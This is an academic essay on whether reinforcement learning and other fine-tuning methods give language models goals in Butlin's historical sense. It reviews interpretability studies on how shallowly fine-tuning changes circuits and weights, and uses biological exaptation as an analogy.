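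Whether DPO meets Butlin's condition depends on where the answers came from. If the network wrote them itself, each token became part of its next input, and the judges then compared the results. This is similar to Monte Carlo control with the learning postponed. If another model wrote the answers, Butlin's statements seem to conflict. The formal condition requires that information about later effects influence the learning process. Others' attempts can supply that information, much as a Q-learner can learn from recordings of someone else's games. But Butlin's remark about language models is stricter. It requires training in which the system's *own* outputs affected its inputs, so DPO on another model's answers does not qualify.

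A similar point applies when developers fine-tune a network on only its own answers that pass a test. The fine-tuning alone would fail Butlin's condition, but the whole process favours answer openings that led to correct answers. *Back to Basics* notes that such methods also implicitly treat the whole reply as one action, so whether they meet the condition depends on the same choice of description as it does for RLHF.

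### Many steps and tools

Reinforcement learning over many steps with tools, which became common in 2025 and 2026, fits Butlin's condition best. Suppose a model has to repair a program. It runs the tests, opens the file named in the output, corrects a mistake and runs the tests again. It gets a reward only if they pass this time. The first test run repairs nothing, but it gives the model information it needs for the next step. If training makes this first run more common because it tends to lead to working repairs, the model has learned to do something for its instrumental value.

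This also removes most of the difficulty about single replies. The network can determine the whole of a single reply by itself, but here the computer produces some of the text, and the model doesn't have the name of the file to open until it has run the tests. We therefore can't treat the whole transcript as one action by the model without attributing the computer's output to it. We could still treat a complete strategy, such as "run the tests, then open whichever file they name", as one arm of a bandit, but we could treat a chess player's strategy the same way.

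The word "agent" in a product's name doesn't show that anyone trained the model in this way. *AI Agent Systems* (2026), a survey of the field, also covers imitation learning, in which a model learns from demonstrations and records of past interactions. The essay *think carefully before calling rl policies agents* objects to the habit of calling everything trained by reinforcement learning an agent, because doing so assumes what needs to be shown. It recommends "policy", a neutral term for whatever maps situations to actions. Butlin's account is partly an attempt to justify the habit.

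### The student that copies

Butlin's mimic was hypothetical, but developers now routinely make networks like it. In distillation, they train a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network. In January 2025, for example, DeepSeek released several small models that it had tuned on about 800,000 examples prepared with its reasoning model R1. DeepSeek used only supervised tuning on the small models, although it had trained R1 with a lot of reinforcement learning.

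If a student network copies its teacher perfectly, both run the tests first, try another route when a command fails, and finish the same repairs. On Butlin's account, however, only the teacher has a goal. Many people will take this as a refutation of the account. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), for instance, ask in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* whether a model's dispositions to act are stable enough for goals to explain them. By that test, either both networks have goals or neither does.

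The verdict is less strange if a goal is a standard that comes from history, and Butlin accepts a similar verdict about Swampman, who would not immediately be an agent. The account also describes a real difference in how the two networks learned. If the teacher had a pointless habit of listing the same directory twice, and each extra step reduced its reward, its training would tend to remove the habit. The student would be trained to copy the habit as faithfully as the useful steps.

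However, the student isn't much like Swampman, who behaves as he does by coincidence. The student behaves as it does *because* the teacher's behaviour earned rewards. When somebody copies a file of tuned weights, the copy keeps the original's functions, and on Butlin's view the frozen copy keeps its goal too. Copying a file doesn't distinguish useful habits from pointless ones either. If goals can pass through a copy of the weights, Butlin needs to explain why they can't pass through a copy of the behaviour.

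Butlin explains that instrumental value accounts only for where the mimic's training data came from, while a reinforcement learner's algorithm is itself sensitive to that value. This is true, but it counts only the mimic's own training as part of the process. If we also included the teacher's training, the whole process would be sensitive to instrumental value, and the mimic would pass. The definition refers to "a process which includes learning" and doesn't specify where the process starts.

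One difference between a copied file and a student could justify the narrow boundary. The copy behaves like the original everywhere, but the student has learned only from a limited set of transcripts. In situations they don't cover, it does whatever its earlier training leads it to do, and no reward selected that behavior. Someone who holds a historical view might therefore reasonably say that the student inherits functions for the dispositions it copied, but that the claim that it inherited a goal becomes weaker as situations differ more from those in the transcripts. On this reading, distillation makes Butlin's version look too narrow, but doesn't refute the idea that goals come from history.

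Putting a perfect mimic through the same reinforcement learning as its teacher might not give it a goal either, because rewards need not change a network that already makes the rewarded choice every time. The same training would change a less accurate mimic, so there would then be more reason to attribute a goal to it than to the perfect one.

Some methods, such as on-policy distillation, fall between copying and reinforcement. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) includes on-policy distillation among the core methods for training a model after its base stage. The student writes its own attempts, and the teacher supplies the probabilities it would have given at each token. In its simplest version, the method meets half of Butlin's condition. The student's outputs become its inputs, but each token gets credit only for agreeing with the teacher at that point, not for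 making a later success possible.

### Butlin's later view and its critics

Butlin has since extended the account in two directions. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argues that reinforcement learning systems meet plausible conditions for minimal agency, and that those that search ahead using a model of the environment can do something that may reasonably be called acting for reasons. The Q-learner goes left because going left has been rewarded, whereas a system that searches ahead can go left because it predicts that the corridor contains a chest.

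Butlin's later paper, *The agency in language agents*, revises the criterion for agency and considers chatbots. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of lecture slides about the debate, summarises the revised criterion. An agent must be able to produce outputs that are explained by its sensitivity to instrumental value. A system has this sensitivity if it responds to information about goals by changing itself so that it is more likely to serve them over several steps. Chatbots tuned by RLHF meet this criterion because the tuning makes them sensitive to instrumental value at the level of tokens, although it works on one prompt at a time and not on whole conversations. Butlin therefore favours the episode, but only within the limits of a single reply.

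The verdict on models without fine-tuning changed more. In 2022 Butlin denied that they were agents, but the later paper treats chatbots without fine-tuning as borderline, because a language model can also learn from its prompt. If the prompt lists several attempts and how well each went, the model may do better on the next attempt without any change to its weights. Whether this makes the model an agent depends on how systematic such learning is.

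This also complicates the case of the mimic. Butlin, in *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience*, a 2026 talk, mentions algorithm distillation, in which a network learns to copy a reinforcement learner's progress from early failures to later successes. The network can then connect rewards in its input with its earlier actions and adjust what it does next. Although it learned to do this by imitation, it is itself sensitive to instrumental value. A network that copies a finished player could therefore get a different verdict from one that copies a learner, though both had only supervised training.

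A system can also get a goal from its prompt rather than from training. The slides describe a virtual town in which software repeatedly asks a language model what each of 25 characters should do next. Each prompt includes the character's goals, such as planning a Valentine's Day party, and its relevant memories. Butlin accepts these characters as agents, but the designers wrote their goals and could replace them without changing the model's weights. So when a tuned chatbot works steadily towards a goal, we have to check whether the tuning gave it that goal or only made the model better at pursuing goals given in its prompt.

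Van Lier and Muñoz-Gil (2024) require more than Butlin does. In *Artificial Agency and Large Language Models*, they hold that an agent must have a history it can access and a repertoire that adapts, and they conclude that the language models of the time were not yet agents. A frozen model with no memory of its earlier conversations would have trouble meeting these requirements, although it could keep its goals on Butlin's account.

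Shea, in *Representation and Agency* (2026), argues that agents also need some unity of purpose. An agent should not undo with one action what it was trying to achieve with another, so it needs mechanisms that weigh its goals against each other in a fairly stable way. Shea is criticizing accounts that define agency by how a system represents and pursues goals, but the point also applies to Butlin's condition, which doesn't cover how several goals fit together. Suppose training rewards a model for finishing the job in some episodes and for asking permission in others. The model might finish without permission on Monday and abandon a nearly finished job to ask for it on Tuesday. Each habit could meet Butlin's condition, but on Shea's view such a model is less of an agent than one that weighs finishing against asking permission consistently.

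Shea and Butlin both treat agency as a matter of degree, though in different ways. For Butlin, a reinforcement learner that starts with random moves becomes an agent gradually, as learning comes to explain more of what it does. Tuned language models differ from Butlin's examples because they are already competent when reinforcement begins. Suppose a base model's repairs work half the time and reinforcement raises this to 95 per cent. By the rough measure used earlier for functions, reward accounts for about 47 per cent of the model's present disposition to produce working repairs. If the same model ran the tests first in 1 per cent of repairs before training and 90 per cent afterwards, reward accounts for almost 99 per cent of that habit.

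Butlin adds that not everything an agent produces is an action. Within a single reply from a tuned model, the decision to run the tests may be an action that serves a goal, while the grammar of the sentence announcing it is left over from learning to predict text.

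## What fine-tuning changes inside the network

Researchers can examine a fine-tuned network to see how much of it comes from pre-training and how much from fine-tuning. Many have concluded that fine-tuning is shallow, meaning that it makes small adjustments and leaves most of what the base model learned in place. This could be a reason to doubt that fine-tuning can give a network a new goal. But researchers use "shallow" in at least four senses, and a change that is shallow in one sense may not be in another.

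### Four meanings of "shallow"

Some researchers say that fine-tuning changes few weights, or changes them in a simple pattern. Most of a network's weights are in large tables of numbers called matrices. A change to a matrix is sparse if it alters few of the numbers, and low-rank if every row of the change can be built by scaling and adding the same few rows. In a matrix with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, adding 0.001 to every number changes a million weights, but the change has a rank of 1 because every row changes in the same way. Adding 0.001 only along the diagonal changes 1,000 weights, but the change has a rank of 1,000, the highest possible, because no row's change can be built from the others.

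Some researchers call a change from fine-tuning shallow when the tuned model still does a task with the same circuits as the base model. A change can also be shallow because it affects only a few positions in the output. For example, tuning might change only whether a reply opens with "Yes" or "No", and the rest of the reply could follow from that word as it would in the base model. A third kind of shallow change is one that is easy to reverse.

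A change could be shallow in all these ways and still alter what counts as success. Turning a thermostat from 15 to 20 degrees moves one small part, leaves the wiring the same, and can be undone in a second. But a room at 17 degrees, which was warm enough before, is now too cold.

### The early studies

Early evidence that tuning is shallow came mostly from small models and simple tasks. In *Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) worked with models whose abilities they could specify exactly. They built some with a tool that turns a short program into a network's weights, and trained others from scratch on strings from an artificial grammar.

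Jain and colleagues took a model that could count how often one letter occurred in a string and tuned it to count a different letter. In some of the tuning data, the gap between the two counts was always the same. If every string had three more *b*s than *a*s, a model that could already count *a*s could get the number of *b*s by adding three. The researchers found that tuned models typically kept the old ability and learned a small addition of this kind on top of it, which they called a wrapper. A simple classifier trained on the network's internal activity could still recover the original model's answer. The old ability also came back after very little further training. The researchers found similar results in language models trained on simple children's stories.

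We would expect fine-tuning to add a wrapper when one of the model's existing abilities is nearly sufficient for the new task. Jain and colleagues limit their conclusion to cases where the pretrained model already has a relevant ability, though they think a large language model will nearly always have one.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studied Llama-7B, a language model with 7 billion weights. Like almost all current language models, it is a transformer, a stack of layers with two kinds of component. Attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information at a single token. The model had to keep track of objects in seven boxes. After reading "The apple is in box F, the computer is in box Q" and so on, it had to complete "Box F contains the".

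The researchers found 72 attention heads in Llama-7B that could do this on their own as well as the whole model. They then tested the same heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model, replacing the output of each remaining head with its average value.

| Model | Tuned on | Accuracy of whole model | Accuracy with the 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | not tuned | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | conversations | 67% | 65% |
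| Goat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 73% |
| FLoat-7B | arithmetic | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads got almost nothing right. The heads also seemed to work the same way in all four models, by passing along the position of the right box in the text. Copying activity from the tuned models' heads into Llama-7B made it better at the task.

This is good evidence that tuning kept and improved the circuit. But when Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models for box-tracking circuits from scratch, they found much larger ones, with 175 heads, which included essentially all of the original 72. So tuning had also brought new components into the task. Nobody had tuned these models on boxes, so the improvement was a by-product of learning arithmetic.

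In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) used DPO to make the output of GPT2-medium, a small model from 2019, less abusive. On prompts chosen to provoke abuse, the model's average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while it became only slightly worse at predicting ordinary text.

Before the tuning, they had found parts of the MLPs that make abusive words more likely. An MLP's output is a sum:

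$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \sigma(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

Here $x$ is the activity that reaches the MLP, $k_i$ determines what triggers its $i$-th unit, and $v_i$ is what that unit adds to the network's activity. The function $\sigma$ maps clearly negative numbers to roughly zero. Some of the vectors $v_i$ pushed the model towards insults and swear words.

DPO left these vectors almost exactly as they were. Every set of weights that Lee and colleagues compared scored above 0.99 against its original, on a scale where 1 means pointing in the same direction. Small changes throughout the network had shifted $x$ so that it triggered the abusive units less. If $x \cdot k_i$ falls from 2 to −3, for example, the unit adds almost nothing, even though neither $k_i$ nor $v_i$ has changed. The researchers concluded that DPO had bypassed the ability to produce abuse without removing it, and they easily brought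 the abuse back. The change was therefore shallow in that it kept the old components and was easy to reverse, but it depended on many tiny changes across the layers.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of research on how networks work internally, reports recent evidence that fine-tuning methods "primarily make shallow edits to existing model representations and circuitry". It cites Jain and colleagues, Prakash and colleagues, and a paper by Lee and colleagues that it dates to 2025, apparently the toxicity study. This generalisation is based on small artificial models, one task in a 7-billion-weight model, and one behaviour in a model from 2019. The survey adds that further training can easily undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests, which supports the claim about reversal in particular. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) cites a longer list of studies for much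 the same view, that tuning mainly adjusts existing circuits and changes the weights little.

### Counting the weights that change

We can check whether fine-tuning is shallow, in the sense of changing few weights, by comparing a model's weights before and after. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for ten publicly available models in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*. Reinforcement learning, which they define broadly enough to include DPO, had left between 68.5 and 96 per cent of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning had left only 6 to 15 per cent unchanged. Even DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning for more than 8,000 steps straight from a base model, kept 86 per cent of its weights unchanged.

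The changes were sparse but spread across nearly every matrix, and their average rank was above 99 per cent of the maximum. Two repeat training runs that updated only the previously changed weights produced almost the same models as the original runs. This suggests that the unchanged weights had played little part in the learning.

How many weights count as unchanged depends on the test used. Mukherjee and colleagues counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001, whatever its size. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a test that accounts for a weight's size, and found that reinforcement learning left 36 to 92 per cent of weights unchanged and supervised tuning 0.6 to 18.8 per cent. The difference between the two kinds of training is still large, but in some models reinforcement learning changed most of the weights.

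Rounding explains much of the sparsity. Networks usually run on weights stored in the bfloat16 format, which keeps only two or three significant digits. A weight of 0.1 has to move by about 0.0004 before its stored value changes, but a typical step of reinforcement learning moves it by about 0.000003, so the change would take around 130 steps in the same direction. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) reports that at each step about 99 per cent of the weights received a training signal, yet about 99 per cent of the rounded weights stayed the same. It also cites a finding from *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) that the sparsity disappears when researchers train entirely in a more precise format.

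Reinforcement learning makes small changes to nearly all of the network's weights, rather than adjusting only a small part responsible for, say, truthfulness. Rounding removes most of these changes. The network uses the rounded weights to produce its answers, so a change that rounding removes has no effect on what the model does.

Separate training runs can change many of the same weights in unrelated ways, so they don't all converge on one small adjustment. Mukherjee and colleagues found that, in two runs with different random seeds, about 60 per cent of the weights changed in one were also changed in the other, compared with about 37 per cent expected by chance. But *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the changes in different models trained by reinforcement learning were nearly at right angles to each other, so the direction of one is almost no help in predicting the direction of another.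 *Sparsity Curse* also found that the changes became less sparse as training went on, which is another reason not to apply results about short tuning to long tuning.

### Thirteen numbers

Fine-tuning can work with very few adjustable parameters. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) started with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of about 7.6 billion weights that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions. They froze all its weights and trained only 13 new parameters. Reinforcement learning on these parameters raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths word problems, from 76 to 91 per cent, while supervised tuning raised it only to 83 per cent.

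Each of the 13 numbers controls the strength of a fixed pattern of changes to the weight matrices, so adjusting just one can shift an enormous number of weights. In the main experiments, the change to any one matrix had a rank of at most 2. Mukherjee and colleagues found almost the reverse, with sparse changes that had nearly full rank. Both kinds of change can make a model much better at maths.

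The size of the improvement is a little uncertain. In a second experiment, Morris and colleagues used a starting score of 88.2 per cent on GSM8K, which other researchers had measured for the same model. Some of the jump from 76 per cent may therefore reflect how they tested the model before training. But harder tests also showed large gains. Across six sets of maths problems, training 13 numbers raised the average score from 40.3 to 50.1 per cent, about two thirds of the improvement from training all the weights, which raised it to 55.2 per cent.

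Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already had the knowledge it needed and that fine-tuning only had to change its style, perhaps by making its answers longer. They found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trainable parameters as Qwen models to do equally well, possibly because Qwen's pre-training data included similar problems. They tested the models only on mathematics.

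The 13 numbers take up 26 bytes, which is far too little to hold much mathematics. This strongly suggests that most of the ability was already there. The small size is only weak evidence about whether the model could have acquired a new goal, because a goal can take very little space to specify. "Answer truthfully" takes up 17 bytes as plain text. If a network already distinguishes true answers from false ones, a tiny change might be enough to make it consistently produce the true ones.

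### Tasks the base model does badly

The early circuit studies may have found little change because the models were already good at the tasks. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) make this criticism in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, noting that GPT-2 already scores about 98 per cent on one popular test. They therefore fine-tuned three models, with 1.4 to 6.7 billion weights, on five kinds of maths problem that the models initially did badly on.

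Wang and colleagues looked for the circuit responsible for each task at several points during the tuning. The components in the circuits stayed largely the same, but the connections between them changed two to three times as fast as the components did. Wang and colleagues describe the result as a new circuit, whereas Prakash and colleagues had described theirs as the same circuit with additions. Part of the disagreement is about what makes two circuits the same, since a circuit that keeps its components but connects them differently could reasonably be called either the same circuit or a new one.

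The size of the difference also depends on the method. Wang and colleagues kept only the 5 per cent of connections with the highest estimated importance, so a connection near the cut-off could enter or leave the circuit after only a slight change in its estimated importance. They also added up the changes between successive points in training, so a connection that left and later returned would count twice. Still, their results make it hard to say that tuning always leaves circuits unchanged.

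In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) found that the changes also depend on the training method. In the small models that DeepSeek distilled from R1, about two thirds of the attention heads in the original circuits were still active, along with many new ones. When Park and colleagues ran their own supervised tuning, new heads appeared early and mostly stayed. Reinforcement learning added far fewer heads, which came and went as the reward rose and fell. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning made activity along existing connections stronger and more varied.

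The function of the new heads is less clear. When Park and colleagues switched off some of them in the smaller DeepSeek model, its score on the 2024 AIME, an American maths competition, fell from 30 to 26.6 per cent. Doing the same in the larger model raised its score from 40 to 53.3 per cent. The competition has 30 problems a year, so the smaller model lost one problem and the larger gained four. Switching off about ten new heads in a model they had tuned themselves pushed its scores close to zero. But in the smaller DeepSeek model, switching off heads involved in answering trivia questions also reduced every maths score to zero, so a collapse like this doesn't show that the heads were specifically for reasoning.

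The method for finding the heads also compared typical openings of the two models' answers, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" and "To determine the". Some of the new heads may therefore have more to do with the wording of a reasoning model's answers than with how it solves problems.

### Learning when to do something

Tuning may change only a small number of decisions in a long answer. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) tested this by trying to make base models imitate tuned models that write out their reasoning. They sorted the tuned models' sentences into 5 to 15 kinds of step, such as checking a result or going back to try another approach. For each kind, they found a vector that made a base model more likely to take that step when they added it to the model's internal activity.

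They then ran the two models side by side and let the base model write every token on which the two agreed. When the models disagreed, the researchers used the tuned model's activity to identify the kind of step it was about to take, and added the matching vector to the base model's activity. They measured how much this closed the gap between the two models' maths scores. For example, if the base model scored 40, the tuned model 80 and the combination 70, the method would have closed 75 per cent of the gap.

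For models trained by reinforcement learning, the combination closed about 76 per cent of the gap on average, even though the researchers steered only 5 to 12 per cent of tokens. For models trained to copy another model's reasoning, it closed only 11 per cent. Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mostly taught models when to use abilities they already had, while copying another model's reasoning gave models new abilities.

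The combination relies on the tuned model to determine when to take each step, so it isn't a base model working alone. Researchers had also trained the vectors to make the base model's next token match the tuned model's. But the reliance on the tuned model for timing fits the conclusion, since the base model is supposed to lack the ability to choose when to take a step. That ability also matters for goals, because a model can learn when checking is useful even if it was always able to check.

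On Butlin's account, reinforcement learning can give a network a goal, but training it to copy a finished player can't. Judging by these experiments, reinforcement learning also changes less inside the network than copying does. This fits poorly with the idea that a new goal requires a deep change.

### Why tuning tends to reweight

There is a mathematical reason to expect tuning to change how often a model gives its existing answers rather than to produce entirely new ones. When developers use reinforcement learning with a penalty for leaving the base model, they try to make this quantity as large as possible for each prompt:

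$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta \sum_y \pi(y)\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

Here $\pi_0(y)$ is the base model's probability of giving answer $y$, $\pi(y)$ is the tuned model's probability, and $r(y)$ is the reward. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two models give the same probabilities and grows as they move apart. Developers choose $\beta$ to set the strength of the penalty. The best possible policy is

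$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

where $Z$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, we can rewrite $J(\pi)$ as $\beta \ln Z$ minus $\beta$ times the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$. Nothing the tuned model does affects $\beta \ln Z$, and the divergence is smallest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose a base model gives a true answer with probability 0.4 and a false one with probability 0.6. The true answer earns a reward of 1, the false one earns 0, and $\beta$ is 0.5. The formula multiplies the true answer's probability by $e^2$, or about 7.39, and the false answer's by 1. This gives 2.96 and 0.6, which we divide by their total, 3.56. The true answer's new probability is about 0.83.

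The ideal tuned model therefore still gives the false answer 17 per cent of the time. A model that always gave the true answer would earn more reward but incur a larger penalty, and its $J$ would be 0.54 instead of 0.63. The true answer's probability would be above 0.999 with a weaker penalty ($\beta = 0.1$) and 0.45 with a stronger one ($\beta = 5$). If two answers earn the same reward, the ratio of their probabilities stays exactly as it was in the base model.

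DPO is derived from the same formula, so it aims at a similar kind of reweighting. Ordinary supervised tuning doesn't, because it trains the model to match the examples however unlikely they were under the base model. Many recent reinforcement learning runs leave out the penalty, but Shenfeld and colleagues found that models trained on their own answers still tend to stay close to where they began. Reinforcement learning favoured solutions to a new task that had a small KL divergence from the original model, while supervised tuning could end up very far from it. Lambert notes that the divergence on the new task also predicted how much of their earlier abilities the models forgot ($R^2 = 0.96$).

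The formula describes only the probabilities of a network's answers, so in principle a network could rebuild all its circuits and still satisfy it. But under the formula, the model only has to change how often it gives its existing answers. That requires little rebuilding, so it is unsurprising when fine-tuning leaves the circuits in place.

### From rare answers to new procedures

The formula multiplies the base model's probability for each answer, so an answer that starts at exactly zero stays at zero. Language models almost never assign exactly zero, but a very small probability can have the same effect in practice. If a solution needs ten steps and the base model takes each correct step with a probability of 0.1, it will find the whole solution about once in ten billion attempts, so training will probably never reward it.

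However, training on easier problems might reward some of the same steps. If that raised the probability of each step from 0.1 to 0.9, the model would complete a ten-step solution about 35 per cent of the time. Training would only have made familiar steps more likely, but the model would now carry out a procedure that the base model effectively never produced.

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) observed something like this in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*. They trained a small model on an artificial puzzle about rewriting strings of letters. One rule might turn "ae" into "c", and another "bc" into "a". During pre-training the model saw only single rewrites. Reinforcement learning then rewarded it for reducing a long string to the right letter within 256 tokens, which was too few to write out every step on the harder problems.

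The model first became better at single rewrites, then began to combine them, for example by turning "bae" directly into "a". Before reinforcement learning, it solved none of the 32 problems at the two hardest levels, even with 1,024 attempts at each. Afterwards, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts.

The researchers got a similar result with Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, on a task that involved simplifying logical expressions. After reinforcement learning, it solved 57 of 160 problems that were too long for the step-by-step method, given 16 attempts at each. The starting model rarely solved such problems even with 1,024 attempts. In 7 of 9 cases, the trained model also correctly used a shortcut that nobody had demonstrated and that training had never required.

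These results are evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning only makes the base model's complete solutions more common, but they don't show that it can create abilities from nothing. When Abdulsalam and colleagues gave the puzzle model less practice at doing several reductions in a row during pre-training, it did not reliably develop the shortcuts. Whether we say tuning built something new depends on whether we mean the individual steps or the procedure that combines them.

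### What these methods can miss

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* reports that a circuit's accuracy can vary a lot within a single task, so a circuit that explains a model's average performance well may be a poor guide to what the model does with a particular prompt. This matters if a goal affects behavior mainly in unusual cases, such as when a true answer would displease the person asking.

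Researchers also choose a task before they look for a circuit, and they tend to choose simple ones. Keeping track of boxes is useful to a model whether it tries to be truthful, tries to please or has no goals at all, so if tuning keeps the circuit for this task, that tells us little about which kind of model we have. Prakash and colleagues treated every MLP as part of the circuit and compared only the attention heads, so their comparison couldn't have detected a change in which MLPs do what. Switching off a component can also make it look unimportant when others compensate for its loss.

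A classifier that reads information out of a tuned network might find the base model's answer still there, as Jain and colleagues' did, even if the network no longer uses it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) urge researchers to consider carefully what they can conclude from the presence of information in a network. To find out whether the network uses the information, researchers need to change it and see whether the output changes.

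Some newer methods compare the internal activity of two models directly, without choosing a task first. One such method uses a crosscoder, which learns a common set of features for both models, to find features that only one of them uses. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that even tuning on a narrow subject leaves detectable signs in a network's activity. It also notes that other researchers have found methodological problems with crosscoders. Researchers have used comparisons of internal activity to study emergent misalignment, in which narrow tuning makes a model behave badly in many other situations.

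Most circuit studies explain how a network produces a single token, whereas a goal in Butlin's sense involves many steps. This is perhaps their most important limitation for a question about goals. A circuit might explain how a model produces the command that runs the tests before a repair, but to find out why that command became common, we would also have to look at what followed it during training.

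## Whether old circuits can acquire new functions

If fine-tuning leaves most of the base model's circuits in place, it might seem unable to give them new functions. On the selected-effects account, a part's function comes from past selection, and these circuits existed before the tuning began. The argument from shallowness goes like this:

1. A network gets a new function only if it gets a new trait that training selected.
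2. Fine-tuning leaves the pretrained circuits in place, so it adds no new trait.
3. Therefore, fine-tuning gives the network no new function.

The circuit studies only partly support the second premise, since tuning often adds components or changes the connections between them. More seriously, even if every circuit survived tuning intact, some could still have new functions, as old structures in living things often do.

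### Feathers, wings and lenses

The palaeontologists Gould and Vrba (1982) coined the word "exaptation" for a feature that helps an organism now but that natural selection didn't build for its present role. Their best-known example is feathers. On one common account, feathers first spread because they kept the ancestors of birds warm. Larger feathers on the arms then helped these animals catch insects, and feathers helped them fly only later.

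The first feathers that helped an animal fly had a new use but, in Gould and Vrba's terms, not a new function. They use "function" only for what a feature was selected to do, and call the useful work of an exaptation an "effect". Selection later modified feathers in ways that improved flight, and flight is the function of those modifications.

The modification that acquires a new function can be small and in a different part of the body from the part being reused, so this vocabulary favours the argument from shallowness less than it seems to. The black heron of Africa hunts in shallow water by spreading its wings into a canopy, which casts a shadow that helps it see fish. Its wings seem to be no different from those of closely related birds that don't hunt this way. Gould and Vrba call the wings an exaptation for shading the water, but they call the posture, and the changes in nerves and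 muscles behind it, adaptations for fishing.

Other biologists also allow an unmodified part to have a new function. Linquist, Doolittle and Palazzo (2020), in *Getting clear about the F-word in genomics*, distinguish a trait's origin function from its maintenance function. The origin function is the effect for which selection shaped the trait, and the maintenance function is the effect for which selection now preserves it by removing harmful variants (purifying selection). A trait can have a maintenance function even if it never had an origin function.

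One example is a stretch of RNA in a fungus. In some strains, the RNA can cut itself out of a longer molecule without help, but in others an unrelated protein happened to bind to the RNA and stabilise it. Mutations that stopped the RNA from working alone then did no harm, and some spread by chance, so those strains now need the protein. Selection never shaped the protein to stabilise the RNA, but it would now remove a fungus whose protein failed to do so. A pretrained circuit could similarly become necessary if tuning made other parts of the network rely on it.

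A part can also take on a second function without losing its first. *The human crystallin gene families* (Wistow, 2012) explains that evolution seems to have recruited crystallins, the proteins that fill the lens of the eye, from existing proteins that happened to suit the lens. One of them, αB-crystallin, also helps protect cells from stress in muscle and other tissues. Some mutations in its gene cause both cataracts and muscle disease, so a single mutation can impair both functions. Garson also allows a trait to have conflicting functions. An antibody could have the evolved function of attacking foreign particles and also acquire, during the animal's life, the function of attacking healthy tissue.

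The first premise is therefore too strong. A new function requires new selection, but that selection can preserve an old trait for a new reason instead of producing a new trait.

### Play-Doh and WD-40

Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024), in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*, argue by analogy with household products that tuning can change what a language model is for. On their account, a product gains a new function only when people put it to a new use and then develop it further for that use. Play-Doh was originally a wallpaper cleaner, but children began to play with it, and the manufacturer then sold it as a toy and improved it as one, with colours and moulds. WD-40 was designed to displace water from machine parts. Many people use it to lubricate things and remove rust, but they find little evidence that the company has changed the basic product to make it better at either.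 They conclude that Play-Doh became a toy, while WD-40 is still "just a water displacer".

They compare language models to Play-Doh because developers adjust a base model's weights to make it answer questions better, rather than just using it as it is. This comparison seems right for tuning that changes the model's answers. An unmodified base model prompted to behave like an assistant would be more like WD-40.

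However, the comparison with Play-Doh is about the whole product. Play-Doh would still be a toy even if its dough were almost the same as the original wallpaper cleaner. A defender of the argument from shallowness could accept that the tuned model is now an assistant but deny that any circuit inside it has a new function.

Grzankowski and colleagues also start from the idea that a thing's function is what someone designed it to do, so the developers' aims help determine a network's function. On the selected-effects account, those aims aren't enough unless training also selects something.

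Their verdict on WD-40 may also be too strict. Suppose the company had tested a cheaper formula that displaced water just as well but lubricated badly, and had rejected it because customers would complain. The product would be unchanged, but lubrication would now help explain why the company kept the existing formula. Lubrication would then have a maintenance function, unlike in the case where the company never considered the cheaper formula.

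### What has the new function

If fine-tuning creates a new function, that function could belong to the old circuit, to the small change that puts the circuit to new use, or to the network as a whole.

The wrapper that Jain and colleagues found, which turns a count of *a*s into a count of *b*s by adding a fixed number, is a good test. In some of the tuned models, deleting just 5 to 15 neurons made the model better at the old task and worse at the new one. If this kind of supervised tuning counts as selection, those neurons are the obvious candidates for a new function, because training kept them for giving the right answers.

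We can explain the model's mistakes by giving the wrapper a new function and letting the old circuit keep its original one. Suppose the wrapper adds three, and a string has four *a*s and seven *b*s. If the circuit miscounts the *a*s as five, the model answers eight instead of seven, and the error comes from the circuit failing at its original function. If another string has four *a*s and nine *b*s, the circuit correctly counts four, but the model answers seven instead of nine because the wrapper failed at its new function.

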